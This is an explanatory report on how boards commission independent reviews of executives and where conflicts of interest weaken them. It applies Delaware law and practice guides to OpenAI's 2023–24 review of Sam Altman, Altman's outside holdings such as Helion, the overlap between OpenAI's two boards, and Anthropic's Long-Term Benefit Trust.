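# Independent reviews of AI company executives: conflicts of interest and what makes a review credible

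## What is a governance review, and who has a stake in its result?

A governance review is an inquiry that a company or its board commissions into how its leaders have behaved or how its oversight works. Boards order these reviews over misstated accounts, suspected antitrust violations, whistleblowers' complaints and executives' personal misconduct. They became a subject of public argument in the AI industry because of the review that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held in 2023–24 after its board removed and then rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company pays for the inquiry and chooses who runs it, and quite a few people in and around the company stand to gain or lose money depending on the result.

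A government investigation can cover the same events as a governance review, but with different powers. Markel and Fedner (2022), in *Internal Investigations*, a guide for company lawyers, advise boards to let a review committee interview any current employee. The committee can only ask former employees for an interview. An agency such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can compel testimony and impose penalties. A review and a government investigation can happen at the same time. Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* (2023) describes a month in which the SEC and a Delaware judge each examined how the McDonald's board had responded to allegations against the company's most senior executives.

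In a technical safety evaluation, by contrast, evaluators test what an AI system can do and how it behaves. A governance review may well cover whether an executive told the board the truth about such tests, but it does not rerun them, and clearing the executive provides no evidence about the model.

### Why the job falls to the board

Much of the relevant law comes from Delaware, which *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, describes as a leading place for companies to incorporate. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. The directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to protect the company's interests and act for its stockholders rather than for themselves. These include a duty of oversight. According to *Important Ruling*, a commentary by the law firm Montgomery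 McCracken, directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any system that brings them information about the company, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

Shareholders usually struggle to hold directors liable for responding poorly to misconduct. *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) addressed a claim that the McDonald's directors had ignored warnings about sexual harassment. Laster accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that they knew of the problem, because workers had filed complaints and gone on strike, and the company's head of human resources had harassed an employee. He still dismissed the claim because the directors had responded with consultants, new policies and training, and under the Delaware test even a grossly negligent response is not bad faith. The shareholders also complained that the board had dismissed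 the chief executive without investigating him properly. Laster answered that the company's charter would have shielded the directors from damages even if they had been careless. The law therefore gives a board much more reason to respond to an allegation against its chief executive than to respond thoroughly.

The board cannot simply delegate the matter to management. In a separate ruling in the McDonald's case, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the head of human resources had his own duty to gather information and report it to the chief executive and the board, which is awkward when the report concerns the chief executive. King & Spalding, another law firm, warns that a general counsel or compliance officer who investigates their own chief executive may face scepticism. Tapestry Networks' *Special investigations* (2024), a write-up of discussions among audit-committee members, states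 that the board must lead once an allegation reaches senior management. One member said the first step is to find out whether the chief executive might be involved, and called this "very difficult to judge".

The full board is not always fit to handle the review either. The chief executive often sits on it, and other directors may have approved the conduct at issue or invested alongside the person accused of it. Boards therefore often use a special committee, a small group of directors who hold the board's authority over a matter in which other directors or executives have an interest. The Delaware Code allows such a committee to exercise nearly all of the board's powers and to consist of a single director. Markel and Fedner recommend at least two independent members and prefer three. They suggest that a board with too few independent directors appoint new ones, who should expect to stay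 on after the inquiry ends.

Some boards still handle such matters themselves. Tapestry Networks' *The audit committee's role in special investigations* (2024) quotes a director who explained that the matter was high-profile and that no one on the board wanted to leave the fact-finding or the decisions to others.

### From allegation to decision

A review starts with an allegation from a whistleblower, an auditor, a government agency or a shareholder who threatens to sue. In the procedure that Markel and Fedner recommend, the independent directors then pass a resolution that records the reasons for the inquiry, its scope (the questions, period, people and documents to be examined) and the committee that will run it. The committee hires its own law firm, which represents the committee, not the company or the full board. The firm's retention letter repeats the scope. Bloomberg Law's *Planning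 for When Things Go Wrong* also recommends defining the scope in both documents, to prevent later disputes about what the investigators were allowed to examine.

The committee's lawyers do most of the daily work. They make sure the company preserves its records, and they read the documents and interview the witnesses. They can build on any document collection the company's own lawyers have already done, but must first check how those lawyers searched and what they selected. Each interview opens with an Upjohn warning, named after a Supreme Court case, that the lawyer represents the committee and not the witness. The lawyer also explains that legal privilege covers the conversation. This rule protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers from compelled disclosure. The privilege belongs to the committee, which may later give it up and disclose what the witness said about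 the chief executive without the witness's consent.

The committee runs the inquiry, even when it hires a prominent law firm. Markel and Fedner insist that the committee set the agenda and approve or reject the lawyers' recommendations. The lawyers should not look for other wrongdoing unless the committee authorizes it, but they should report any they come across.

At the end, the committee presents its findings in writing or aloud, often with slides. If the committee can only make recommendations, the full board votes on what to do, ideally after directors with a conflict of interest have recused themselves, or stepped out of the decision. A conflict of interest is a financial, personal or professional stake that could pull someone's judgement away from their duty. The review may lead to new controls, a dismissal, a lawsuit or no action.

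### Four roles

A headline such as "law firm clears chief executive" runs several separate acts together. It helps to ask four questions about any review.

The board, or its independent members, normally commissions the review through a resolution. A committee and its law firm conduct it, sometimes with forensic accountants or other experts. Anyone who finds or judges the facts is a reviewer, so the committee members are reviewers as much as the lawyers are.

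The board's resolution determines whether the board keeps the final decision on the findings or gives it to the committee. If the board keeps it, Markel and Fedner want the resolution to state that the findings do not need the board's approval. The directors can then decline to act on the findings, but they cannot send them back for rewriting. Whether an executive did something is a separate question from whether he should keep his job, so a board may keep him after a damning report or dismiss him after a mild one.

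Under Markel and Fedner's minimum, the independent directors who have no conflict hear the report. The committee decides whether the conflicted directors may hear it too. The minimum does not include staff, investors or the public.

When a company announces an "independent review", "independent" usually describes the law firm that investigates. Even if that firm has no conflicts of interest and does honest work, the committee that hired it may have chosen the questions badly, and the board that receives its findings may have already made up its mind.

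### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent if they have no ties to the subject, or to anyone with a stake in the result, that are strong enough to affect their judgement. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants to the profession's code of ethics, separates independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means that the auditor's thinking is free from influence, and independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider would regard the auditor as independent. The GAO's *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, on the rules for audits of US government programmes, also calls for both, and the GAO has its own staff attest to their independence every two weeks.

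A reviewer must be impartial and also appear impartial. If an impartial reviewer looks compromised, the subject's critics and allies will each reject a finding they dislike. If a reviewer looks impartial but is not, the damage is worse because people rely on the result. Outsiders cannot observe a reviewer's state of mind, so they must judge impartiality mostly from what they can check, which is ties, money and procedure.

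Judges use the same kind of evidence. Markel and Fedner list ties that Delaware courts have counted against a director's independence, including a private plane that a director and her spouse co-owned with the controlling shareholder, and a 50-year friendship with the company's chairman. Neither proves that the director would have made a biased decision. Markel and Fedner therefore advise boards to assume that someone will challenge the committee's independence in court. If the court finds that the committee was not independent, the committee can lose the protection of the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to board decisions made in good faith.

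The opposite condition is capture, in which a review serves the interests of the people it examines or the people who pay for it. This can happen without anyone lying. In an example from IFAC, the chief executive of a very important client threatens to fire an audit firm if it spends extra time on some overseas transactions. A firm that gave in could still report truthfully on everything it had looked at.

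A law firm conducting a review is only partly comparable to an auditor. An auditor writes a report that outsiders are meant to rely on, while a law firm gives confidential advice to its client. The firm can therefore meet every duty it owes to the committee without telling the public anything.

### Who gains or loses

The executive under review has the most at stake, including a job, a reputation and often a fortune in shares. Even an executive who will not be fully cleared benefits from a short inquiry and mildly worded findings. In the McDonald's case, shareholders objected that the board had let its chief executive keep millions of dollars in pay by dismissing him "without cause". They also alleged that a fuller inquiry would have found three more improper relationships with employees.

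Investors who believe the company's value depends on the executive under review want that person to stay and the matter closed before the next fundraising. But an investor who plans to hold for ten years has some reason to want any bad news now. Commercial partners worry about contracts and continuity, and some are also investors. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive openly backed Altman after his removal, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

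Employees of a private company often hold shares they cannot sell on a stock exchange, so they wait for the company to arrange a sale to outside buyers. A scandal involving top executives can delay that sale or lower the price. The people who made the complaint may also be employees, and they want the review to support their account and may fear retaliation if it does not.

Directors also have a stake in the result, because a thorough inquiry into a chief executive also examines the people who supervised him. The McDonald's shareholders alleged that the directors had rushed the chief executive out on easy terms to keep their own failures out of court. Laster found no adequate support for that in the facts they pleaded, but directors in general do have an incentive to avoid scrutiny. Their interests can also run against the executive, since a director who voted to remove him would like the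 review to find that the removal was right.

The law firm also has a stake, because it would like more work from this company or from the next board that needs a discreet inquiry. The usual safeguard addresses a firm's past work for the company, but not the work it hopes to get. Markel and Fedner rule out the company's regular outside counsel and any firm that has recently worked for it.

The standard checks on directors have a similar gap. *Internal Investigations Special Committees Resource* (Markel and Murray, 2017), an earlier version of the same guide, gave two common conflicts: taking part in the alleged misconduct and potential liability for it. By 2022 the list also included benefiting personally from the misconduct and being close to someone involved. All of these concern a director's connection to the misconduct, and none obviously covers a director who had nothing to do with it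 but would lose money if the chief executive left.

The Delaware Code treats a director as disinterested if he is not a party to the matter, has no "material interest" in it and has no material relationship with a person who does. A material interest is a benefit, or the avoidance of a loss, that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity, but benefits that go to the stockholders generally do not count. The definition governs transactions rather than reviews of conduct, so it applies here only by analogy. Applied this way, a director whose shares would fall along with everyone else's if the chief executive left has no material interest in the departure. A director whose other business sells to the company could have one, because the other stockholders get no share of those sales.

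## What ties AI executives and directors to their investors and partners?

Sam Altman holds no direct shares in OpenAI, but he has invested in other companies, several of which do business with it. On 12 May 2026, Elon Musk's lawyers showed a court a list of nine such companies, in which Altman held more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, over the company's change from a nonprofit to a business.

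The largest item was Altman's $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company with no revenue. He also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs. By the end of 2025 he had sold his Reddit shares, which were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit listed in 2024. Reddit signed a content deal with OpenAI that same year.

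These holdings don't all matter equally. Cerebras, a chip maker, has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in it was worth $3.2 million. Forbes puts his fortune at $4 billion, so that stake gives him little financial reason to favor Cerebras. Helion gives him a stronger one because it accounts for roughly two-fifths of his fortune.

Altman has presented his lack of OpenAI shares as a sign of good faith, telling a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did the job because he loved it. His salary in 2024 was $66,000. But he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, as he confirmed in testimony covered by Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Unlike OpenAI, listed companies usually pay their chief executive in shares and bar large outside stakes, so that the executive gets rich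 only if the company does well.

### The Helion proposal

The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026 that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead Helion's next funding round with about $500 million, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. The previous round, announced in January 2025, had valued Helion at $5.4 billion. When Altman made the request, Helion was running short of cash and had missed its own deadline for a machine that produces more electricity than it consumes.

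An example with invented holdings shows why the valuation matters so much. Suppose an investor owns 10% of a startup worth $5.4 billion, a holding worth $540 million. New investors then agree to put in $1 billion at a price that values the existing business at $35 billion. With the new cash the company is worth $36 billion, and the old investor's share shrinks to 10% × 35/36, or about 9.7%, which is worth $3.5 billion. The old investor has gained almost $3 billion without investing any more money, because the new investors agreed to a higher price.

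The gain is only on paper until the investor sells the shares, but banks will lend against them before then. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line at JPMorgan and uses the loans to invest in more companies, the Journal reported.

The 10% figure is hypothetical, and the best source for Altman's real stake is his own testimony. Under cross-examination, he confirmed that he owned about a third of Helion, worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, according to the technology news site GeekWire. If that stake had risen in step with the proposed valuation, it would have been worth about $10.7 billion before any dilution. Altman therefore had an interest in a high price, even though he was chief executive of the buyer, OpenAI.

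OpenAI turned the investment down. Some of the employees who considered it doubted that Helion's technology would work. But OpenAI signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion then cited that contract in talks with other investors. Thrive Capital, a large OpenAI investor and a loyal supporter of Altman, prepared to lead a smaller round at $15 billion. That round went ahead in June at $15.5 billion and took Altman's stake to at least $4.1 billion, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). The article is openly hostile to Altman and relays American reporting, so its figure for his stake deserves some caution.

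A contract can therefore benefit a shareholder even when the investment he asked for is refused. Altman pointed out in court that Helion has never delivered any power to OpenAI, and he described the companies' 2024 agreement as a way to have the opportunity later. But when investors price shares in a company with no revenue, they give some weight to an agreement with a famous customer.

Altman's approach to SoftBank is harder to police because OpenAI was not a party to the resulting deal, so its board had nothing to approve. The Japanese investment group was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI when Altman asked it to join Helion's earlier round, a person familiar with the discussions told the Journal. SoftBank invested, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, surprised some of his staff by handling the deal himself. SoftBank may have found it difficult to refuse a request from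 OpenAI's chief executive during those negotiations, but nothing in the Journal's account shows that the two deals depended on each other.

The third case is Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which Altman holds shares through his family's investment firm, Hydrazine. In the summer of 2025 he asked whether it would work with OpenAI on data centres in space, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. When the Journal asked about those talks in December, people close to OpenAI said they were no longer active, though discussions of a launch agreement continued into 2026. OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman co-founded. He sits on its board but owns no shares, according to his spokesperson.

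The evidence for these ties is uneven. Information about Altman's holdings comes from a court exhibit and his own testimony. The Journal's reports of the $500 million proposal and the SoftBank request rely on unnamed sources.

### Brockman's two interests

Unlike Altman, Brockman owns a large piece of OpenAI itself. He disclosed during the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth 30b*, 2026). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about 3.5% of the company. He also owns part of Altman's family fund and has stakes in two startups that Altman backed, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026).

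The two interests would influence Brockman differently in a review of Altman. His OpenAI shares give him a reason to want whatever keeps the company's value up, which might or might not mean keeping Altman. His share of the family fund ties part of his money to Altman's own investments, including any that gain from a deal with OpenAI. A reviewer who interviewed Brockman would need to know about both interests, as would anyone deciding whether he should help choose the reviewer.

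### The inquiries of 2026

James Comer, the committee's Republican chair, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 that he was investigating whether executives use nonprofit money to inflate the value of other companies in which they have an interest. He asked for a briefing from the officer who oversees OpenAI's audit committee, which the board set up after Altman's return, to review conflicts of interest among directors and officers. He also asked for all documents about the audit committee since 2015 and for OpenAI's current and past conflict policies. The deadline was 22 May.

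OpenAI's board said it had strengthened its conflict policy but never disclosed the details, so the request for policies addresses a gap. The audit committee's findings were also never made public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). OpenAI did not immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

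Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before it sold shares to the public. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters. A second Journal article, carried by the Hindustan Times, named six of the ten states and quoted the attorneys general as arguing that Altman's interests had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance" because he holds no direct equity. The attorneys general warned that state pension funds could bear the cost of any self-dealing and asked for details of why the board had removed him in 2023.

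Neither letter is independent evidence about Helion, because Comer and the attorneys general both relied on the Journal's reporting. The three documents describing the proposal therefore amount to one source. Their motives are also open to question. Comer had supported Musk's work in the federal government, and critics accuse Musk and other competitors of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. These doubts don't affect the contents of the court exhibit.

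OpenAI's defence came mainly from its board chair, Bret Taylor, who testified on 11 May that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies. Taylor was well placed to know what Altman told the board, and he was speaking in court. But he also runs Sierra, an AI company that is an official partner of OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of OpenAI's restructuring. Some shareholders had floated Taylor as a possible replacement for Altman, so it isn't obvious whether his interests favoured defending Altman. His testimony was about disclosure, and an executive can be completely open about a holding and still press the company to do something that makes the holding more valuable.

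OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement for a share sale to the SEC on 8 June, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The filing was confidential, so the public could not read it. At the end of September, Altman postponed the sale until the company could make "confident safety decisions", according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). The postponement also delayed the point at which OpenAI must publish its dealings with its own executives.

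In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* still listed Comer's investigation and the letter to the SEC, with no outcome for either. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had meanwhile written to Altman about a different subject, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight exists.

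### What recusal leaves out

Altman's main answer to the accusations is that he recused himself. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what that meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported.

Those steps come late in a deal. Someone first has to suggest the other company, argue for it and get staff to work on it. Altman told the court that he had suggested a partnership with Helion to OpenAI's directors late in 2022 and recommended it, Reuters reported. He said he was recused "on both sides" from the agreement that followed in 2024 and did not sign it. Both statements can be true, but the directors who voted without him were still voting on an idea he had brought them, about a company whose board he chaired.

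Altman stayed involved for longer in the content deal with Reddit. Molo told the court that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman answered that others took part too, that the board kept approval of the final terms, and that this was a "standard corporate recusal". He added that the deal grew out of mediation under a legal threat, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it.

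The best argument for a narrow recusal is that the executive with the conflict is often also the one who understands the business, so a board that shuts him out completely may get a worse deal. Altman said he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power. Barring him from dealing with any energy company that competes with Helion would take away a good part of his job, whereas a recusal limited to Helion would still let him negotiate with its competitors.

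Staff also know what their chief executive wants after he has left the meeting. Some OpenAI employees stayed out of an internal chat channel about the Helion investment because they feared their comments might end up in court, according to the Journal article that Mint carried. The company lost their candid advice when it needed it. But OpenAI refused the $500 million investment, so objections evidently reached someone who could say no. Recusal seems to have worked in that case, at least for the vote.

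The SoftBank request shows another limit of recusal. Directors and executives can only recuse themselves from decisions the company is making, and OpenAI made no decision about SoftBank investing in Helion. Only a rule on what executives may ask of OpenAI's investors would have covered the request.

The same gap exists in a governance review. An executive who takes no part in the vote to commission one may already have told colleagues which questions are worth asking or which law firm would be a sensible choice.

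### The two boards at OpenAI

Recusal also works only if enough people without a conflict remain to make the decision. At OpenAI, this depends on two boards with nearly the same members.

OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since October 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The Foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

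The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. California's are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, and Delaware's are in a separate statement. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across the two documents in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). Only the Foundation can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and OpenAI must give advance notice of major governance changes, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The term the coalition considers most important requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone when they decide on safety and security.

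It's unclear how far that term would apply in a review of the chief executive. An inquiry into whether he misled the board about a safety test would presumably count as a safety matter, but one into whether he steered an energy contract towards his own company probably would not. The directors could then also weigh the shareholders' interests.

The terms also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the PBC's board, one of them the chair of its safety and security committee, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The first was Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. The second was Paul Christiano, whose appointment OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

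Christiano once worked at OpenAI. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems in line with human interests, and advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is a full member of its own board and of the safety committee, and a non-voting observer at the PBC. If he had a vote on both boards, he would not have satisfied the condition.

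Some people in AI safety were unhappy. A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that affiliation with OpenAI had in the past led safety researchers, including the commenter, to behave with less integrity. The objection is to the affiliation itself, so changing how board seats are allocated would not resolve it.

*OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors as sitting on the PBC's board as well. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives who joined in July 2026. If the PBC's board commissioned a weak review of its chief executive and the Foundation had to decide whether to accept it, nine of the eleven people voting would be judging their own work. The other two could ask questions and object, but they could not outvote the rest.

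The overlap can help with oversight, because directors who sit on both boards know what the business is doing. A separate nonprofit board might learn about problems late or only through the management it oversees. But the overlap also makes these directors the Foundation's main source of information about themselves. OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence.

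California also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. But the PBC's board decides whether a director meets this standard, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. OpenAI has listed Taylor and Adam D'Angelo as independent directors of the nonprofit. Taylor's company is an OpenAI partner, and D'Angelo has a personal stake in Cerebras, the chip supplier, according to the report card. These ties do not settle whether a court would consider them independent.

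Even the two directors who serve only the Foundation oversee an endowment that consists largely of OpenAI stock. If a harsh finding about the chief executive cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation's stake would lose about $13 billion at the 2025 valuation. The directors would not lose money personally, but they would have less to give away.

### Anthropic's trust and its investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to give the people who choose its directors less of a financial stake in the company. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board but carries no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company set up the trust because the law allows a public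 benefit corporation's directors to weigh the public interest but makes them accountable only to stockholders. Weinberg, a business reporter, writes that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and get no shares.

An Anthropic trustee therefore loses nothing directly if a review of the chief executive lowers the share price. The OpenAI Foundation would lose directly from a similar fall in OpenAI's share price. However, Anthropic describes only the trustees as financially disinterested, not the directors they elect.

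The trust elects four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the founders, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. She would have to stay out of any review of him, and the directors elected by the trust would have to run it.

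Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the price Anthropic set for its November 2026 listing. Anthropic has limited such investors' voting power. Its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%. But their contracts also give them influence. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to the filing exhibits described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A board deciding whether to remove its chief executive would have to consider how its suppliers might react, even if none had a vote. In November 2023, investors pressured OpenAI's board even though they did not control it.

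OpenAI has similar ties. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of its spending went to related parties, a category that includes large investors, according to 新智元's summary of leaked figures from the confidential filing. Microsoft, which owned about a quarter of OpenAI after the restructuring, also bought shares in Anthropic's private placement.

### Musk on both sides

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in 2026. He therefore had power over both the buyer and the seller. A higher price favours xAI's investors at the expense of SpaceX's, and Musk's own gain depends on his stake in each company. Recusal does little to remove this conflict, because the remaining directors and managers still work for a company he controls.

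Weinberg reports that SpaceX then adopted a share structure that gave Musk extra votes, before listing in June 2026. Public shareholders who doubted the purchase could sell their shares or sue, but they would struggle to elect directors willing to investigate it. OpenAI's staff and board, by contrast, could reject Altman's Helion proposal.

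## What happened in OpenAI's review of Sam Altman?

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They also took Greg Brockman off the board, and he quit the company in protest the same day. One, Ilya Sutskever, was the company's chief scientist. The other three did not work there: Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at a research centre, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples, so most staff had to guess why.

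### Why the board acted

The directors had evidence, though the public learned about most of it much later. Sutskever testified in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three outside directors, had asked him for screenshots to support what he was telling them. On the first page of the document he prepared, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (2026) that Sutskever and others had assembled about 70 pages of internal messages and other material, which accused Altman of misleading senior managers and the board, particularly about safety. They also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description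 of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei compiled these documents while they worked at OpenAI, and both later founded other AI companies.

Toner gave a much fuller public account on a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board and misrepresenting what was happening at the company, and had sometimes lied outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also accused Altman of concealing that he owned OpenAI's startup fund and of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She added that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and had supplied screenshots.

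Altman's outside investments were another worry. In its May 2026 letter, the House Oversight Committee quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the directors knew little about his holdings and could not work out how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

All of this comes from people who voted to remove Altman, people who helped them, or reporters who spoke to both. Altman rejects the central charge. When Musk's lawyer asked him in court whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so", according to Hairsine's report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

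### Five days of pressure

Altman's dismissal put a lot of other people's money at risk. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion, which would have let employees sell some of theirs. Thrive suspended the deal, according to The New Yorker. After Altman returned, The Information reported that the purchase would go ahead.

Microsoft had more to lose than Thrive. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" for technology it was not developing itself, GeekWire reported. On 20 November 2023 Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman, Brockman and several colleagues for a new research team, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere else to work. In a letter that day, they threatened to resign unless the board did. Of about 770 employees, 745 signed it, including Sutskever, who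 publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The letter shows how badly the directors had misjudged the company. It's much weaker evidence about whether Altman had misled them, because most signatories had presumably never seen Sutskever's document, and many stood to lose a share sale if OpenAI collapsed. Toner later said that employees had also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", so her account of the calls is second-hand.

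OpenAI had two replacement chief executives in those days. The second, Emmett Shear, promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to write a full report, but he lost the job before he could hire one.

### The bargain over the new board

The negotiations over Altman's return were partly about whether anyone would investigate him. Bloomberg News reported that one condition for his reinstatement was that the board clear him of wrongdoing. But the departing directors made an inquiry a condition of leaving, Farrow said in the Decoder podcast interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. Altman agreed to an inquiry, and he and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being.

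Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, so the new board had one member who had voted for the dismissal and knew the evidence behind it. The two new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The New Yorker reported that both joined after close conversations with Altman.

A court exhibit supports part of The New Yorker's account of Altman's proposal to Nadella. On 21 November, Altman exchanged texts with Nadella, Microsoft president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. He proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director, GeekWire reported after the court released the names. The New Yorker says the proposal also had Taylor handling the investigation. GeekWire's account of the exhibit does not mention this,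 so that detail rests on the magazine's reporting.

Either way, the man under investigation helped to choose the people who would oversee the investigation, and he did so before it had begun.

But Altman did not choose the new board alone. Smith objected to Summers, calling him "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him", complained that the arrangement was "bullshit", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could phone Summers that night. Altman seems to have settled for a compromise, though he had spoken to the proposed directors first. The old board also had to agree. Taylor and Summers later wrote that the former directors, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Investors had reportedly put Taylor on their own list of possible directors, which suggests that he was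 the candidate nobody would veto.

Microsoft had no formal say in who joined OpenAI's board, but Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Nadella objected to Bing Gordon, a venture investor who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he opposed both because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Neither got a seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board four months later. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The texts don't show whether any director acted on those suggestions.

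Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced.

The three-person board was temporary. One of its tasks was to appoint a larger board, on which both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats, according to reporting by The Verge cited in Fortune (2023). The directors supervising the inquiry into Altman would therefore also decide whether he got his board seat back.

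### What WilmerHale did

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024.

According to OpenAI's announcement, the special committee chose the law firm WilmerHale. Some retellings say Altman chose it, but no public document contradicts the announcement. OpenAI did not say who proposed WilmerHale, whether the committee considered other firms, or whether anyone asked Altman for his opinion. He influenced the choice indirectly by helping to select the committee's members, but it is not known whether he influenced it directly.

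The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. It briefed the committee several times during the review. This amount of work suggests that the review was not purely for show, but readers can't tell from these figures which witnesses the lawyers left out or what they asked the others.

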